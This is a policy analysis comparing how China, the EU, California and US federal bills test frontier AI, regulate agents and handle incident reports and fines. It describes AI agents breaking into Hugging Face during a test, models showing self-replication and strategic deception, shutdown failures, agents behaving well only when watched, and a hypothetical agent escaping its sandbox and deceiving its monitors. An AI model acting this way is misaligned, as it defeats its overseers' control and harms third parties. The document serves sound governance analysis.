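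The standard comes closest to addressing frontier risks in its provision that companies should check for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. Companies should also keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve users. Both measures mainly protect the model from attackers. The standard also provides for a new in-house assessment after each important update, which could become useful if the assessment covered more.

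Zhang and colleagues see the standard's numerical pass marks as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set technical safety thresholds. That seems right, and it makes the gap easier to close. The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market, so it could enforce a test for hacking ability as soon as it added one to the assessment, though writing a reliable test would be harder.

### Voluntary commitments and frontier tests in China

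Chinese companies have promised more than the filing rules require. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised "alignment checks", which test whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

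The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the session that updated the commitments in July 2025. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. Signatories now promised to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read the new wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but it is vague enough to cover much less. A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty.

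The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published that month is more specific. Developers who follow it would predict a model's abilities before training, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. The framework sets yellow and red lines for dangers including hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes it easier for people to acquire and spread harmful agents.

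The framework recommends two sets of questions to assess how close a model is to that line. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench tests laboratory research skills, such as planning experiments. A high score is a warning sign, but it does not prove that an amateur could grow a pathogen with the model's help, because that also takes equipment and practical skill.

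The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models against these lines in July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or for AI research beyond human control. Some reasoning models reached the yellow line for copying themselves or for strategic deception, and most models reached it for persuading and manipulating people. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical threats. These results are reassuring only about models from mid-2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

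The state can do some testing of this kind itself. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. In November 2025 it rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is much closer to a test of dangerous abilities than anything in GB/T 45654, but a high-risk rating has no consequences under the filing rules.

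Companies' own results are harder to judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results. It could have good reasons for withholding details that would help attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests were difficult or how the models did.

### The EU: a report to the AI Office

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to assess the risk of loss of control before it sells a model with systemic risk. The Code also singles out three other dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

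The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework that divides each danger into tiers according to what a model can do. For cyberattacks, the lowest tier might be a model that explains known software flaws, the next a model that finds new ones, and the highest a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do. The developer also estimates when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, which gives regulators some time to prepare.

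The developer then applies this framework to the new model by testing it, adding safeguards and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria set beforehand. It also runs lighter tests at "trigger points" during the model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when a wider group of users gets access. The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators. A developer can go without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators.

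The results go into a Model Report, which describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. The report is confidential, so it can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the developer sells the model. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. A developer that releases a badly tested model could therefore lose the European market soon afterwards.

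### California: publication without permission

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, which thresholds they use and what they will do when a model crosses one. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Developers are also legally required to follow the framework they publish.

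SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than its release. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent, if any, outside evaluators took part. The law does not require it to use outside evaluators.

California cannot refuse permission to release a model. A company that published a framework with weak thresholds, tested its model against them and reported the results honestly could comply with the law and still release a dangerous model. Publication does let journalists, investors and rival researchers criticise the framework, and it makes it harder for the company to lower its standards unnoticed. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, which must describe the tests and safeguards "in detail".

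### What company frameworks actually promise

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies companies' published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier AI. This approach is attractive to a legislature because companies understand their models better than officials do and can revise a framework faster than Congress can amend a law. However, its success depends on what companies put in their frameworks.

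*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies, none of them Chinese, on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that matched the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

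Loss of control was one of the weakest areas. Companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Phrases such as "may consider" left them free to decide later whether to pause development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, a regulator will struggle to show that it broke that promise. Stelling and colleagues add that SB 53 does not make clear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

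Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, since each company could point to another's release to justify its own. DeepSeek's three levels, published a year later, have the same weakness.

The scores rate written commitments, so a company can score well with excellent rules that it ignores, and a cautious company can score badly because its document is vague. Civil aviation has also had decades of accidents to learn from, and a young industry would probably look poor in comparison. The frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine model developers, so some companies may have improved theirs since. Even so, the low scores are a good reason not to rely on a framework that nobody outside the company has checked.

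### How Washington stopped two models in June 2026

The US federal government tests frontier models mostly by agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary arrangements with developers and concentrates on national security (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. September's Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

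Voluntary testing did not prevent a forced shutdown of two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The company cut off access to them on 12 June because of US export restrictions. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. The hacking abilities of the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had alarmed the Commerce Department, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

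The US government can use export law to stop at least some models today, even without a law on AI safety. But export law is poorly suited to this because it exists to keep technology from foreign buyers and governments. It sets no safety test that developers could prepare for or outsiders could check. It would also be an odd basis for acting against a model mainly because it might escape from an American laboratory.

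### The FRONTIER Act: auditors and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make much of the voluntary system compulsory. Its duties include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and they grow with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

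Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that raises concerns about the burden on new companies, describes two kinds of outside check in the July text. Auditors would examine each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company used the model internally. This second requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

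The difference between an auditor and a verifier matters because Stelling and colleagues found weak frameworks. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months, promises to test for hacking ability once a year, and does so. An auditor would have to pass it, but a verifier could object that it should test more often.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could impose emergency restrictions when such a risk was imminent, and could suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

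Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but that its full text had not appeared a week later. The revision would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would have considerable freedom to decide what "acceptable" means.

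### MONITOR and SAFE: licences and resident evaluators

Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. With a law, companies would at least know in advance what they had to prove and to whom.

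The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

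| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Revision of a July bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What happens before release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Evaluators test the model, and the government can block it |

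The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure. MONITOR would keep an advanced model off the market until the regulator approved it, much as China does with chatbots now, while FRONTIER would let the company release it unless officials found a reason to stop it. A licence is safer if a single bad release could cause irreversible harm, but it also delays every harmless model.

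SAFE would fill the most important gap in China's filing system, which does not apply to a model that only its developer uses. Resident evaluators might also notice problems that a company leaves out of its written reports. But over time they could become too friendly with the people they supervise, a known problem when inspectors work alongside an industry.

The draft's biggest weakness is timing. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, routine testing might not begin until December 2028.

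Passing any of the three bills will be difficult. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Democrats would therefore need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in practice. Trump could still veto a bill that passed, and AP notes that he has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

### Anthropic's narrower proposal

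In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and it uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

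The draft would also bar every other department, agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The events of June support this argument, because the government acted then without first persuading a judge that disaster was imminent. Anthropic also had an interest in the change, since the government had shut down its models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

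There is a fair argument for involving a judge, because a government that can switch off a company's main product without showing evidence could use that power against a political opponent. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. But a requirement to show imminent danger works better for a model that is about to help someone attack a power grid than for one that might escape human control at an unknown time. It would be very hard to prove that small errors in a system's goals, which Zeng Yi worries about, pose an imminent danger.

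### Who would do the testing

All these American proposals need more skilled evaluators than the government now has. Companies can pay far more than universities or agencies, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. Evaluators for the SAFE AI Act would have to come from the same small group. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, FedScoop reports. That is small compared with the $10 billion in spending that the July bill uses to define the largest developers.

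Private verifiers would ease the shortage but bring a conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER Act is meant to address this through licences, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly review of the market by Congress's audit office. Amuse on X fears that only a few firms would qualify, so new developers would wait months for an appointment. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead, because he does not think audits by outside firms are enough.

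Testing is also getting harder technically. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their actions are increasingly difficult to understand. China has the same problem, despite its larger system for approving chatbots. Officials who can check whether 90 per cent of a chatbot's answers are acceptable would need quite different skills to detect an agent that behaves well only when it is being observed.

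## AI agents, incident reports and penalties after release

Tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour, so regulators also need rules for after release. China has written more about agents than the EU or the American states, and it sets the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents. But those deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules, which are based on damage to networks and data, not on whether an AI system escaped control. The EU can impose by far the largest fines on a big developer. California's SB 53 lists loss of control as a reportable incident, but only if someone dies or is injured.

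### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Much of the text promotes agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 typical uses, in fields from scientific research to social governance.

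The part on safety tools calls for better tools to help people discover, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant agent behavior", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records and the agent starts deleting them. Monitoring software detects the unusual number of deletions, pauses the agent and alerts an employee. If the agent carries on, the software revokes its password, and the company then restores the records from a backup. Recovery is much harder once the agent's actions have effects outside the company, because the company can't take back a sent email or a leaked trade secret.

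The guidelines' wording on these abilities is weaker than The Straits Times reported. The newspaper wrote that the guidelines require developers to improve them, but the passage is part of a point about improving the software used to build and run agents. In the bilingual edition from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the Chinese sentence has no subject and does not specify who must build the tools, how well they must work or by when.

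The guidelines are firmer about who decides. They call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that it may make alone. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. The guidelines don't specify which tasks belong in each group. As Geopolitechs points out, ordinary product features such as paying a bill, deleting a file or approving a loan could therefore become regulatory questions.

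A user's right to the final say is only useful if the user can exercise it before the agent causes harm. An agent may carry out thousands of operations on one task, and approving each of them could take as much work as doing the task without the agent. The right also protects only the user, since a criminal who uses an agent to steal from a bank's customers has the final say too. Other points in the guidelines address such cases by calling for built-in behavioural limits, traceable records in important uses and measures against automated attacks and fraud.

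"Loss of operational control" appears in a list of security risks, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and software vulnerabilities. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributes a similar risk, "behavioral loss-of-control", to agents' high autonomy and broad permissions. An office agent that had an administrator's password and misunderstood an instruction would be enough to cause it, which makes this a much more ordinary danger than the intelligence explosion that Qing Yuan described in *Qiushi*.

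Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic. They think people can always cap an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off. These precautions are sensible, but the shutdown failures and break-outs that TC260 described four months later suggest that some models can get round them.

### What force the guidelines have

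The guidelines are a policy document and contain no fines, so a regulator who wanted to punish a company would have to rely on another law. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads them as a supporting document for the "AI Plus" plan. Wang thinks they are aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, and expects legislation to follow. These organisations will probably take the guidelines seriously even without fines. A state hospital buying an agent, for example, has little reason to choose one that doesn't comply with them.

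The guidelines' most important provision in practice sorts agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant ministry would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on companies' self-assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

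This division saves effort, but an agent's job is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do. An office agent with internet access and good hacking skills could reach a hospital's servers from an accountant's computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, not working in a sensitive sector. An agent's permissions and abilities would be a useful second criterion.

### A mandatory standard by the end of 2027

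China is also preparing a national standard on AI agents that would bind companies, officially titled "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" in English. It is the first of 29 projects in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice dated 27 June that launches work on mandatory national standards. Most of the other projects concern machinery.

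The drafters have 18 months, the longest period on the list, so the standard would be due in late December 2027. Companies may then get more time to adapt. The CAC is in charge and has assigned the work to TC260. The named drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The standard is the only one of the 29 for which the notice plans an English edition, so the authorities presumably expect foreign companies or standards bodies to read it.

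The notice does not define the standard's scope. The word "application" in the title suggests that the standard covers agents that companies put to use, and perhaps not experimental agents inside a developer's laboratory. If the final text is that narrow, it will have the same gap as the Interim Measures for generative AI.

Two voluntary documents give a better idea of the likely content. On 1 July TC260 released a guideline that covers agents from assessment and deployment to retirement, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Later that month it published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that these cover identity authentication, access control and secure communication. The public could comment from 29 July to 12 August,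 according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*.

Such controls would stop many attacks by outsiders but would be less effective against an agent that uses a valid password for something its operator never intended.

### The Framework's appendix on agents

An appendix to TC260's 2026 Framework sets out a risk-management framework for AI agents, separate from the general rules for grading AI risks. It is the longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in Chinese. Like the rest of the Framework, it is voluntary.

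The main text identifies four places where an agent can go wrong:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions, drifts away from the task or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tools:** the agent relies on a plug-in or service that an attacker has tampered with.
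- **Memory:** the agent stores false information, or an attacker steals what it has stored.

Problems in an agent's memory are easy to overlook because the harm may come much later. An attacker could plant a false bank account number in a purchasing agent's notes in March. A test of the agent's answers in April might find nothing wrong, and in June the agent could send a supplier's payment to the false account.

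TC260 also explains how an error in reasoning becomes an attack. An agent may have network access and permission to run programs and edit files. If its behavioural limits, isolation and live monitoring are all weak, it can act directly on a bad plan. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who discussed the Framework on state television, calls the attention to agents and robots a structural shift in AI governance, because what an agent does online now affects the physical world.

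### Who must report an incident, and how fast

China's binding deadlines come from cybersecurity measures that the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and that took effect on 1 November. The measures apply to almost any organisation that runs a network in China, whereas the EU and the two American states place their duties on AI developers.

| Rules | Who reports | What counts as an incident | To whom | Deadline |
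|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident measures (binding) | Network operators | Harm to networks, systems or data above set thresholds | Usually the provincial CAC office; for critical infrastructure, its supervising department and the police | 4 hours; 2 for central state bodies; 1 for critical infrastructure |
| China's AI emergency guideline (voluntary) | Providers of generative AI services | Harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, in four grades | Regulators | No binding deadline of its own |
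| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Disrupted critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
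| California's SB 53 (binding) | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampered or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Largely the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

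According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident reaches the reporting threshold for an ordinary Chinese company if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), leaks the personal information of more than a million people, or disrupts essential services for more than 100,000 people.

Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report incidents in the lowest of the four grades. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says they must, while Zhong Lun says they need not. The text supports Zhong Lun, since Section 4 of the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* applies the reporting duty only to the upper three grades.

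Four hours is too short to find out why an agent misbehaved. The measures therefore let a company report the basic facts first and add the cause later, with a full analysis due within 30 days of the incident's end. Under the EU Code, a developer similarly sends an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Act itself only requires developers to report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days.

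China has a guideline for emergencies in generative AI services, which China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates to 15 September 2025. It sorts incidents into 10 categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), and grades them by the importance of the service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Under the guideline, companies prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and may suspend or retrain a model after an incident. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest grade, and mass leakage of sensitive personal data as an example of the second-highest.

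Concordia AI found no loss-of-control scenario in the guideline. It still sees the guideline as useful preparation, because a company with a trained response team and a contact at the regulator could use both in a more dangerous emergency. That is plausible, though the team would need new drills, because taking a chatbot offline stops it from spreading false news but may not stop an agent that has already copied itself to another company's computers.

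Most of these rules require a report only after damage has occurred. If an agent disabled its shutdown script and an engineer cut the power before it did any harm, the Chinese measures would not require a report, and the EU Code probably wouldn't either. SB 53 comes closest to covering such a near miss. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to undermine their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This duty does not apply when the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Gong Ke's comparison with civil aviation suggests a wider duty, since aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses.

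### Penalties on paper

China raised the fines in its Cybersecurity Law through an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the same amendment added an article on AI. That article supports AI research and promises better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI points out that it creates no new duties for developers. The higher fines therefore apply to cybersecurity failures, whether or not they involve AI.

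| Law | Who imposes the penalty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| China's Cybersecurity Law | The CAC, the police and other authorities | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for the person responsible |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
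| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A court, in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The maximum fine under China's Cybersecurity Law applies to extremely serious damage, such as an important network losing its main function. A lower band runs from 500,000 to 2 million yuan, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*. If an incident also breaches the Personal Information Protection Law, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover, Zhong Lun notes. A Chinese company could therefore face a much larger fine if an AI agent leaked customer data than if the agent only escaped the company's control.

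The gap between the maximum fines in the EU and California grows with the size of the developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, or 3 per cent of its revenue, but only $1 million in California. Small developers can face a higher percentage in the EU because the maximum fine is never below €15 million. The Commission could therefore fine a company with €100 million in turnover up to 15 per cent of that turnover.

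Under SB 53, California can fine only large frontier developers, and only for failing to publish a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own safety framework. It cannot fine a company under SB 53 simply because its model caused harm. The EU can fine companies for breaching any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, or for refusing to give the Commission information or access to a model.

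The power to stop an AI system can matter more than a fine. Under the Cybersecurity Law, Chinese authorities can suspend a company's business or close its website or app, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, which helps explain why Governor Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers in November.

Heavy penalties can also tempt a company to hide an incident. China's measures try to offset this by allowing a lighter penalty, or none, for a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. A company that reported late or falsely, with serious consequences, faces a heavier penalty.

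### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record of acting against AI services, but mostly over content, impersonation and missing registrations. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Its targets included unregistered services and tools that clone people's faces or voices without consent. These cases show that the CAC can act quickly against many products, but they are little guide to how it would handle an agent that escaped its developer's control.

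About two weeks before the May guidelines, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a developer of general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, China Policy reports. The government relied on an economic law, as Washington did when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. A fine within the first four months was unlikely, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. New York's penalties are not yet in force.

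On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Whether OpenAI took enough care is a broader question than whether it committed the missing reports and broken promises that SB 53 punishes. If the state wins on that point, the judgment could show other developers which safeguards a court expects. But in early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the allegation was still unproven.

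### One escaped agent under three regimes

Suppose a large developer is testing a new agent's programming skills. On Monday morning the agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into a logistics company's servers and copies the personal details of 1.2 million customers. Repairs will cost the equivalent of 8 million yuan, and nobody is hurt. Both companies find out at noon.

**If the incident happens in China**, the logistics company must report it to the provincial CAC office by 4 pm, because it exceeds the thresholds for both losses and personal data. If the company's servers counted as critical infrastructure, the deadline would be 1 pm. The company must also tell the police immediately if it suspects a crime. The developer operates a network too, but the measures do not specify whether a company must report harm that its own system caused to another company's system. The authorities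 could order either company to fix its security and could fine it for failures.

Chinese law is vaguest about the agent. The agent was not a public service, so the filing rules do not apply, and the recalls in the May guidelines depend on other laws. A Chinese developer would probably stop the test anyway if the CAC asked. The amended Cybersecurity Law could still apply to a foreign developer, because it now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). Before 2026 it covered only foreign activity that endangered critical infrastructure. In serious cases the authorities can freeze a foreign company's assets in China, but this would have little effect on a developer with no assets there.

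**If it happens in the EU**, the logistics company normally has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, to notify its data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation. If the developer sells the model in Europe and follows the Code, it must report the serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, by Saturday. The Commission could then demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has never put the model on the European market, it can argue that none of these AI duties apply. The AI Office might then learn about the agent only from the data protection authority or the press.

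**If it happens in California**, the developer may not have to report the escape under SB 53. The agent escaped control but injured nobody, and the damage is far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. If the agent fed false records to the developer's monitoring software, the developer would have to consider whether this deception materially increased catastrophic risk and, if so, tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the agent only used an existing gap in network security, the developer might have nothing to report. The office could not order the model's shutdown in either case, but the attorney general could sue, as in the OpenAI case. From January, a developer covered by New York's law would face much the same question, with a deadline of 72 hours.

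If the agent instead copies only 10,000 customers' details and the repairs cost 1 million yuan, the Chinese company no longer has to report under the incident measures, on Zhong Lun's reading. The European developer could argue that the breach was not serious, and the logistics company's data breach notice might not mention AI. Although the agent would have escaped in exactly the same way, its developer could be the only one who knew about the escape.

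## Proposals for a general Chinese AI law

A general AI law could require developers to report every agent that escapes their control, whatever damage it does. China has no general AI law. The State Council listed one among its planned bills in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In 2026 officials promised "comprehensive" legislation on AI but have not published a draft or set a date for one.

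### Small rules, written quickly

China regulates AI one problem at a time. The CAC and other ministries have written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Another set, in force since July 2026, covers companion chatbots. Providers may not simulate a romantic relationship with a minor or clone a real person without consent, and they must remind users to take a break after two hours, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations*.

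Chinese officials call this style of lawmaking "small, fast and agile" (小快灵). Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, said at a press conference on 27 May 2026 that it lets the government respond quickly, according to Huanqiu, a news site of the People's Daily group. Wu's examples included supplies for cruise ships in port, which shows how narrow such rules can be.

Ministries can issue and revise these rules themselves, whereas the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions. But a 2021 State Council notice usually limits fines in ministry rules to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life, health or financial security. Ministry rules also cannot create a new licence under China's Administrative Licensing Law, so requiring a licence to train a dangerous model would take a law or a State Council regulation.

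### How the AI law left the legislative plan

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a yearly plan of the laws they intend to work on.

| Plan | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | A draft AI law, among bills being prepared for the NPC Standing Committee |
| State Council, 2024 | The same |
| State Council, 2025 | No AI bill, only a general promise of legislative work on AI's "healthy development" |
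| NPC Standing Committee, 2026 | AI's "healthy development" as a subject for research and drafting |
| State Council, 2026 | A promise in the preface to speed up "comprehensive legislation", but no AI bill |

The State Council gave no public reason for dropping the bill in 2025. The promise of comprehensive legislation is new in the 2026 plan, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). The 2026 plan therefore commits to more than the 2025 plan, but less than the 2023 and 2024 plans, which named a specific law.

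The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the lists in the 2026 plan are long. *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), translated by China IP Law Update, names 14 bills that the State Council will submit and 28 more that it is preparing, including laws on blood donation and detention centres. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), has 34 bills for review. AI appears only in a lower category, alongside farm support and online abuse, for which the committee will schedule reviews "as circumstances allow" (视情).

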